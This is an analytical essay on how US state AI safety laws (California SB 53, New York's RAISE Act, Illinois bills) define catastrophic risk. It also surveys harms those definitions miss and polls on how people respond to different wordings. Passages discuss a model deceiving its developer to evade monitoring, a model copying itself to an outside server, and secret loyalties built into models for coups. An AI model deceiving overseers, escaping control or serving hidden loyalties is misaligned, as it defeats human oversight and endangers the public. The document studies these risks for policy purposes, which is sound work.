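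Accidents also fit poorly. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set drug doses on its own, and a fault in the system kills 60 patients in one night. A person who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault, since both ordinarily require guilty intention or recklessness. The system did not evade anyone's control either, because it was doing the job the hospital gave it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have handled this better, since they covered crimes of gross negligence. In SB 53's findings, the legislature warns of catastrophic risks from "malfunctions", but a malfunction seems to count only if the model evades control or does something that resembles a listed crime.

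California's definition also excludes risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, such as a textbook. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 200 people, the risk of those deaths would not count as catastrophic.

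### Lower thresholds for reporting

The law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", some of which fall far below 50 casualties. Three of the four kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death or bodily injury. For the last two, one minor injury is enough.

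The fourth kind requires no injury and is the closest the law comes to treating a model's behavior as a warning in itself. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but California and New York can fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so.

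Earlier drafts would have required companies to report more kinds of events. The July 2025 version of California's bill covered any unauthorized access to model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered the theft or escape of weights, unrequested autonomous behavior by a model and the failure of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. Legislators in both states later limited most of these categories to events that injure someone. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also lets them choose whether to tell officials about many near misses, the kind of event from which airlines learn a great deal.

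California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of an incident. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of model weights counts under these protections if it causes property damage, even when nobody is hurt. An employee who assesses catastrophic risks may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk before any incident occurs.

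### Four cases

In the first case, a cult makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model, releases it in a train station and kills 51 people. The attack meets the definition, with one death above the threshold. It would not meet the definition if the cult had found equivalent instructions on a public website or used an ordinary bomb. The developer would normally have to report the attack as harm from a catastrophic risk. It might argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, so there was no "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, but this would be hard to argue about nerve agents, which the companies already test for.

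In the second case, unconnected groups carry out ten such attacks over a year, each killing 40 people and seriously injuring fewer than ten. The model has contributed to 400 deaths, nearly eight times as many as in the first case, but no single incident passes 50. The attacks are not reportable as losses of control either, because the model did what its users asked. New York's first version would probably have counted the deaths together, because it had no single-incident limit. California's July draft would have covered the attacks if one organization had carried out all ten as a "scheme", but perhaps not if the groups were unconnected.

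The developer would still have obligations after the first of these attacks, because the definition concerns risk, and a model that has helped someone kill 40 people could foreseeably help someone else kill 60. The developer's framework should therefore address that risk even though none of the attacks was itself catastrophic. The single-incident rule limits what the developer must report more than what it must prepare for.

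In the third case, a model copies itself to an outside server and harms no one. No catastrophe has occurred, and without a death or injury there is no reportable loss of control. The developer must report the escape only if the model deceived it and thereby demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because read literally it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer watched an escaped model approach a hospital's network, any sensible company would call the authorities, but this law would not require it to tell anyone until a patient was hurt.

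The escape may still reveal a catastrophic risk. If the model could foreseeably injure more than 50 people, the risk exists before anyone is hurt, and a large developer must handle it under its framework. Developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and their frameworks must cover models that get around oversight.

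The fourth case is a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that cuts a company's market value by $2 billion. California and New York both exclude this loss because their laws do not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to property. Without that exclusion, it might have qualified, since both laws define property as "tangible or intangible". The company's other losses still count, so if the attack also destroyed $1.1 billion worth of equipment and data, that damage alone would exceed the threshold. A model that stole shares worth $2 billion would presumably also meet the threshold, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves and not just some of their value.

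Excluding falls in share prices makes sense, because a rumor can cut a company's market value by billions of dollars, and an embarrassing product launch might otherwise have counted as a catastrophe. But the exclusion also removes a measure of damage that is easy to observe, and leaves the harder job of valuing lost data or a ruined reputation.

### A threshold that protects the company

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses nearly the same figures for the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. It defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights, through a weapon of the listed kinds or through criminal conduct by a model acting alone. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly,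 had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

The shield matters most in cases of negligence. Normally, the families of people killed by a carelessly made product can sue the maker without showing that the maker was reckless. Under SB 3444, they could still do so if 99 people had been killed or seriously injured, but not if 100 had been and the company had published its documents. The company could therefore have reason to argue that the toll was higher than the families claimed.

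The bill also has no single-incident limit, so the harm from separate attacks could add up. In the first RAISE Act that omission expanded the company's duties, but here it would expand the company's protection. The ten attacks with 40 deaths each might together amount to a critical harm, and the developer could claim immunity for all 400 deaths.

Immunity gives a company a reason to be open about the dangers of its models. Without it, a company that fears ruinous lawsuits might publish as little as possible, since anything it wrote could become evidence. But the bill requires little in exchange. The protocol need only contain a "high-level summary" of the company's tests and safeguards, and no outside body has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The company can skip even these documents if it reasonably foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already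 evaluated in a similar way.

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that publishes a fully compliant framework can still be sued if its model causes deaths.

### Why officials used numbers

The sponsors and governors said more about why they wanted regulation than about why they chose numerical thresholds over warnings of extinction. Their reasons have more to do with evidence and ordinary product safety. In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules informed by the observed development of AI. Wiener, in his statement for the July hearing, cited the experts' report on growing evidence of severe harms such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. He also stressed that companies would report only "carefully defined" incidents.

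Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, called it the kind of "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" that people would expect of any company working on a potentially dangerous product, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, according to Dougherty. He said governments had built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

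Didech also said that the harms were not theoretical, citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility. Two years earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described SB 1047 as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Legislators could now point to past events. But Didech's examples fit the purpose of his bill better than its definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 315, a shooting inspired by AI is not a catastrophic risk, however many people die, and the attack on the utility could qualify only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control.

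The California committee's September analysis cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning about extinction and notes that loss of control was one of the concerns behind it. It also says that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue AI. The bill mentions loss of control in its findings but does not mention extinction or existential risk. New York's amended act has a nearly identical finding that refers to "catastrophic risks" but omits California's examples, including loss of control.

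Numerical thresholds are easier to apply in law than a standard such as the loss of humanity's long-term potential. An attorney general can count casualties, but a court would have to settle a philosophical question to decide whether that potential had been lost.

The political advantage is probably larger. A legislator who thinks that extinction by AI is science fiction can vote for a law about nerve agents and cyberattacks without changing their mind. An early version of SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0. In Illinois, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, passed the House unanimously, and only five senators opposed it. Both bills were also much weaker than SB 1047, so these votes don't prove that the wording won anyone over. But a bill whose first section said that AI might kill everyone seems unlikely to have won the same majorities.

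### From 51 casualties to everyone

California's casualty threshold of 50 is 200,000 times lower than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic certainly counted as a global catastrophe in 2008, and its damage threshold is 10,000 times lower than theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reported that California could become the first state "to regulate catastrophic risk". The phrase was correct in the new legal sense, but a reader who knew only the older sense would have expected a much more ambitious law.

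The low threshold benefits people who worry about extinction. Any AI catastrophe that caused extinction would meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths, and if it involved an engineered disease or a model that had escaped control, it would normally involve the listed conduct too. Developers therefore can't ignore such a danger, even though the law never mentions extinction. If the risk is foreseeable and material, they must not make materially false or misleading statements about it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

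But the duties do not increase with the number of people at risk. A company whose model might help poison 51 people and one whose model might exterminate humanity must publish the same kind of framework and the same kind of report. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation in both cases, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of a large developer. The amount depends on the severity of the *violation*, so a court might fine a company more for concealing a graver danger, but only up to the same limit. (New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations.)

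Under these laws, a company's framework "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Since a large developer has to comply with its own framework, a voluntary promise to take stricter precautions against worse outcomes becomes enforceable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already have different levels of safeguards for different capabilities. But a company can also write an undemanding framework and comply with it easily. Illinois tries to improve compliance with annual independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the most significant difference between SB 315 and the laws it was modeled on. Yet Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor only checks whether the company is following its own plan, so a company could do everything it had promised and still release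 something risky.

The scale of a disaster could make a legal difference only in deciding whether a risk is "material". Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. If the disaster would kill 51 people, the expected toll is about 0.005 deaths, and many people would call the risk immaterial. If it would kill all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. A court that considered both the probability and the size of the harm could find only the second risk material, while a court that considered only the probability would treat the two alike. The statute does not specify which approach is right, so companies will have to decide for themselves until a court or regulator does.

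Reporting rules are also much less useful for the largest disasters. After an attack that kills 51 people, the state can investigate, and other developers can fix the same weakness. Bostrom thought this kind of trial and error was impossible for existential risks. For those risks, the useful reports are the ones about deception and escape made before anyone is hurt, and California and New York narrowed these categories. Widening them again would probably do more to prevent extinction than adding the word "extinction" to the definition.

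California has no regular procedure for revisiting the threshold. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "catastrophic risk". SB 1047 would have raised its damage threshold every year with inflation. SB 53 keeps its damage threshold at $1 billion, so it will slowly fall in real terms, while the number of people stays at 50.

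## Outcomes that casualty thresholds and loss of control leave out, 2024–2026

Suppose AI systems take over nearly all paid work in the next few decades. People live comfortably on government payments and still hold elections, but nothing they buy, say or vote for has much effect on what happens. Nobody has died, and every AI system has done what its owner asked. Many people would consider this one of the worst things AI could do to humanity, but no developer in California would have to report it, because the state's law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The usual definitions of loss of control don't clearly cover it either.

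Since 2024 researchers have described this outcome and several others that the newer terms miss, each for a different reason.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run. Voting and consumer choice also help, but the paper argues that this dependence may matter more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

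In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies sell to ordinary people because they have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Firms and workers who see this coming also have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes AI even more attractive. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might get no early warning from their pay.

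Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have had to offer them schools and political rights in return. Every government has also been limited by the fact that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

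An ideology that ruins its believers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Fixing one of these problems may worsen another. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by sharing out the profits from AI, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Companies, governments and individuals could bring all of this about by following their ordinary incentives, without any AI system seeking power.

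Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of influence shrinks toward zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Only the absolute kind would cause many deaths, and those deaths would come gradually, with no incident for a company to report.

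"Loss of control" is a closer fit, and some writers stretch it to cover this case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the heading "gradual loss of control", and Kulveit and colleagues mention a gradual loss of control "of our own civilization". But loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* involves AI systems that nobody controls. Here each system may follow its instructions perfectly, and an engineer inspecting them one by one would find nothing wrong.

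People who expect gradual disempowerment to end in everyone's death can call it an extinction risk. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result, and they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that people will gradually hand the Earth over to AI in a way that kills everyone. But the term "extinction risk" leaves out the version in which people lose power and go on living in comfort.

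*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a weakness, since workers who are losing their jobs can still vote for politicians who promise to slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the example shows only that such campaigns can delay regulation.

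### Small harms that add up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is also concerned with gradual change, but in her account it ends abruptly. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligence that suddenly kills everyone, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is similar in that individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

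Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, and people keep their opinions to themselves because they are under constant surveillance. Hackers can get into everything from refrigerators to power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't calm people who have stopped believing them. Regional conflicts grow into wars while each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others.

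The blackout could count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws if a frontier model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight. But a healthier society would probably have survived it. The companies whose products spread the lies and eliminated the jobs may have contributed just as much to the collapse, and the laws would not have required them to assess this.

"Existential risk" covers the result, but imperfectly. Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. On that reading, the blackout was the catastrophe and the decades that made it fatal were background. Bostrom's 2002 scheme accommodates slow ruin better because it includes the whimper. He noted that early choices might decide whether a whimper happened, even if it took a long time to play out.

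The least convincing step in the scenario is that nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast trouble can spread, but the connected world also recovered from it within a few years. If people did recover from the collapse, it would be only a global catastrophe, which is all Kasirzadeh claims in a weaker version of the hypothesis.

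Her account also suggests a way to resolve the dispute between Geoffrey Hinton and the researchers whose concerns he had called less "existentially serious" than his own. If disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs can together bring down civilization, people who work on them are working on existential risk in the strict sense, and not only in Kamala Harris's wider sense of "existential".

### Seizing power with AI that obeys

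In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could take over a country using AI that works as intended. Seizing power has always required help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse, but sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that other institutions, such as the armed forces, later adopt unknowingly. A few people could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. An AI company's chief executive might combine all three, while a president would more likely rely on the first.

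"Loss of control" is the wrong term for a coup carried out with AI, because the plotters have more control than anyone should. One reader of the report joked on the forum LessWrong that if an AI took over a country and handed the power straight back to the person who had asked for it, "alignment is working". The same reader argued more seriously that such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they could hardly ask other people to monitor it.

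A casualty threshold does not cover a bloodless AI-assisted coup. Even a violent one might not qualify in California, where a model's crimes count only if it acts without meaningful human oversight, because the plotters would be directing the model. The state's exemption for lawful activity of the federal government leaves another gap. A coup is illegal, but a president could lawfully prepare for one by buying autonomous weapons and replacing civil servants with software, and the new rulers would decide what was lawful once they took power.

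Most such coups would not be existential catastrophes either, because the regime would have to last and to reach most of the world.

### Regimes and values that never change

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who studies lock-in, defines the term as a situation in which some feature of the world, typically a bad one, stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. The post itself calls this definition "a bit vague".

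Dictators have so far had trouble making their rule permanent, partly because their supporters can change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could much more easily guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters. The regime could also use AI to watch its subjects and perhaps tell when they are lying. States with bad governments sometimes lose to rivals with better ones, but a world government would have no rivals, so its constitution might last an extremely long time.

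In 2022, William MacAskill warned Scott Alexander that a slogan about extinction would overlook locked-in values. He returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that what we do now could have very lasting effects even if humanity survives. Some longtermists think these effects will fade over thousands of years unless humanity dies out, which would make extinction almost the only outcome worth preventing for the sake of the far future. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary for the research group Forethought, MacAskill lists other developments that could make effects last, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident of it.

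Beliefs might also become fixed without a dictator imposing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from what people write and people learn from the models. If each relies too heavily on the other, confidence in a false belief can grow without new evidence. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the range of concepts narrowed at about the time new versions of the models came out. This partly supports the hypothesis, but it is far from showing that the narrowing is permanent.

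Nobody is hurt when a belief becomes permanent, and a locked-in regime may avoid any single incident that kills 51 people. "Existential" is the only term that fits these outcomes, but people can't be sure at the time that it applies. Greaves notes that if a catastrophe is defined by what actually follows, someone who watches a totalitarian takeover can never be certain that it was a catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Officials can't get proof of permanence while the regime lasts, which is a good reason to regulate the risk of lock-in rather than the event.

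Greaves also has some sympathy for readers who find "existential" an odd word for outcomes in which everyone still exists. One answer is that a flourishing future would no longer exist.

Writers on how AI risks are framed also raise the possibility of vast suffering, which a locked-in regime might cause. People who think reducing suffering matters far more than adding happiness may fear such suffering more than extinction.

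### Losing what everybody knows

The slow decay of shared knowledge is the hardest of these outcomes to recognize, because each step toward it can make somebody better off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this decay might happen.

A person who wants to invest savings needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much they can afford to lose. Studying the subject teaches them both. Some of the general knowledge then reaches other people, but since nobody rewards the investor for that, the investor ignores this benefit when deciding how much to study.

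Now an AI agent gives each person a recommendation tailored to their circumstances. Each person sensibly studies less and still makes a better decision than before. But because everyone studies less, the community adds less to its stock of general knowledge. As that stock shrinks, studying becomes less useful, so people do even less of it. In the model, if people reduce their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero, however much the community started with. More accurate AI therefore helps people up to a point and harms them beyond it.

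Some evidence supports the early steps. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), which criticizes the model, puts the fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow at 25 percent. But fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge if somebody had already answered many of the missing questions.

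According to the same critique, the model depends on how strongly people cut their effort when AI advice improves, which nobody has measured. Another objection is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. This objection has become stronger now that AI systems prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues did consider a version in which AI generates some data without human help. In that version, the collapse can still happen unless the AI's data is a perfect substitute for human effort, but some general knowledge survives.

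"Knowledge collapse" has a second meaning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes a researcher named Peterson, who defines it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, as chatbots give millions of users similar answers. People might then study as hard as ever and still come across fewer points of view, whereas in the economists' model they stop learning because the advice is so good.

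### Outcomes against terms

The table compares the five outcomes with the terms from earlier sections, on the assumption that gradual disempowerment leaves people prosperous and the coup is bloodless.

| Outcome | Extinction | Catastrophic risk (state laws) | Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Loss of control (Safety Report, 2026) | Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No: no incident and no casualties | No | Doubtful: each system may obey | Yes, if permanent |
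| Accumulative collapse | Only if nobody survives | Perhaps the final shock, but not the earlier harms | Yes, once society collapses | Not necessarily | Yes, if civilization never recovers |
| AI-enabled coup | No | No: no casualties, and people direct the AI | Only if the economic damage is enormous | No: the AI obeys the plotters | Only if it lasts and reaches most of the world |
| Lock-in of a bad regime or bad values | No | Not in itself | Only if it kills or gravely injures thousands, or does enormous economic damage | Only if nobody can direct the AI systems that enforce it | Yes, if bad enough |
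| Decay of shared knowledge | No | No | Perhaps, through economic damage | No | Only if people can never rebuild what they lost |

Existential risk is the only term that could apply in every row, because Bostrom and Ord defined it by the final outcome for humanity, whatever the cause and however long it takes. But it doesn't cover a coup or a collapse that people eventually reverse, and anyone who applies it has to judge what counts as a good future.

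The European Union's "systemic risk" comes closer to covering the outcomes in the table than the American statutes do, because it includes harm to society as a whole. But of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names, only manipulation and loss of control resemble those outcomes.

### Whether anyone can measure lost influence

A regulator who wanted to add these outcomes to a law would first have to define them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority, and says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a scale of human agency from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every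 realistic means of regaining their influence. But the scale does not specify whose influence counts or over which decisions, so a country where 1,000 people decide everything might score high or low.

Companies' own criteria for which risks to consider can also exclude some outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that considers a risk only if it can simulate a threat scenario leading to the catastrophe and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment could meet the second condition, since slow harm can be irreversible, but it would probably fail the first because nobody can simulate 30 years of economic change.

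Researchers have made more progress with individuals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a person's "empowerment" by how strongly their actions affect what happens next. Suppose a robot that works for one flatmate takes charge of the kitchen door. The other flatmate can still get into the kitchen, but only when the robot opens the door. A measure of which outcomes are still possible would show no change, but the second flatmate's empowerment would fall.

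*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for people who rely on an AI adviser:

*disempowerment* = *V*<sub>alone</sub> − E[*V*<sub>advised</sub>]

*V*<sub>alone</sub> is how well the person could have done without the adviser, and E[*V*<sub>advised</sub>] is how well they can expect to do after relying on it, both judged by what they wanted at the start. If someone could have reached 70 alone and can now expect 60, the index is 10. It is negative if the adviser leaves them better off. The index does not yet cover an adviser that changes what people want, a serious omission for anyone worried about culture or lock-in.

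*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how individual use could affect a whole civilization. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, the economy could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be in charge.

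Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators for whole societies, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these are weak. Laws, for example, were getting more complicated long before AI. But it would be informative if all of them moved in the same direction for ten years, and a statistics office could start collecting the figures before anyone agreed on a definition.

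One objection to accumulative risk is that it is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs. This only partly answers the objection, because a regulator also needs to know where the critical threshold is, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question to later research.

### Other laws, and laws that can pass

Someone who accepts that all these outcomes are possible might still object to calling them catastrophic risks in an AI statute. Constitutions and criminal law already deal with coups, antitrust law with concentrated economic power, and labor law with the bargaining position of workers. An AI developer is also badly placed to assess gradual disempowerment, because it would result from the choices of thousands of companies, each of which could truthfully report that its own contribution was small.

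*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) borrows from labor law. It proposes that people bargain collectively over the information AI companies need, and presents this as a way to address catastrophic risks. Using an older kind of law therefore doesn't require seeing the danger as less grave.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a limit to this approach. Strikes work only if employers need workers, and a constitution protects people only while those with weapons respect it. These laws may therefore work well at first but become useless as disempowerment progresses. That is a reason to strengthen them soon, but it doesn't show that a wider definition of catastrophic risk would work any better.

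A wider definition might also keep a bill from passing. When California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy opponents, they merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed two industry groups as opposed and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, as opposed unless the bill changed further, though it noted that some might not have had time to update their positions. A bill that also made companies assess their effect on employment or democracy would presumably have met more opposition. The federal bill to ban superintelligence refers to the "disempowerment of humanity", but it has not become law.

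### Proposed remedies

The smallest change would be to count casualties from connected incidents together, as early versions of the California and New York bills did. This would do little for most of the outcomes in the table, which may involve no casualties. Kasirzadeh's broader proposal for accumulative risk is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from bank to bank. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would continue alongside this network.

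To preserve human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

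The remedy for knowledge collapse, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the economists' paper, is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and a government would probably struggle to defend deliberately making medical advice worse. It could more easily support public archives and forums, since better ways of pooling what people learn always leave them better off in the economists' model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve learning in their model, and that replacing them with a single global system makes at least one kind of learning worse.

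The most specific proposals concern who may direct powerful AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy it from more than one supplier. They also recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a seizure of power and have auditors look for secret loyalties. Auditors could test at least some of these safeguards before anything goes wrong, for example by ordering a model to help a general arrest the legislature and seeing whether it refuses. A secret loyalty would be harder to find, because whoever built it in would also have tried to hide it.

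## How the public responds to each wording: message tests and polls, 2023–2026

Campaigners have begun to test which words win public support for laws on these risks. In a June 2026 poll of likely American voters, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI "is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed", according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September, 73 percent of the Americans Quinnipiac University polled were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 11-point gap does not show that "loss of control" is the stronger phrase, because the first poll measured agreement with a statement and the second measured concern.

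The polls don't support that conclusion, because they differed in more than wording. One pollster asked people to agree or disagree, while the other asked how concerned they were. The pollsters also surveyed different people, three months apart. The June statement included a demand on Congress, which someone might support without thinking the danger is very great.

### What a message test can show

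A message test removes these other differences. Suppose researchers randomly split 3,000 people into two equal groups. One group reads that AI could cause human extinction and the other reads that people could lose control of AI, in texts that are otherwise identical. The researchers then measure a response, such as whether people sign a petition. Because the split is random, the groups should be about equally old, conservative and worried to begin with. If one group signs noticeably more often, the wording is the likely cause.

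A researcher needs nearly 1,600 people per wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share who sign from 50 to 55 percent. It also matters which response the researcher measures, because people may like a phrase that doesn't worry them, or worry about a danger and do nothing. Without a third group that reads nothing about AI, the researcher can tell which text works better but not whether either works at all.

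### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the best-known test of messages about AI risk, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

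Each respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times, and the whole sample judged almost 16,000 sets. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling, falls when they pick it as the least compelling, and is zero when they do both about equally often. The method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages.

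Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children came second, and all three did almost equally well. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and existential risk came last. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was lowest "across all demographics" is slightly exaggerated. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

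A single message could change a theme's result. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the theme's average would have been zero without it. Each theme had only three messages, so the score for existential risk may also depend partly on which three the researchers chose.

The scores also only compare the messages with each other. A message that came last may still have had an effect, because the study had no control group that saw no messages. Respondents were also predicting what would influence them, and people do not always predict this well. Messages about jobs did best in the survey, but people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

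### The wording or the harm?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk do badly with the public: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

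The first reason fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, even though these weapons also kill people in huge numbers. Focus group participants who talked about children kept returning to two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. So people will engage with a message about death, at least when it is someone else's. The paper predicts that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion about the book of that name in March 2026. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. However, this audience was self-selected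 and heard a whole evening of argument instead of one sentence.

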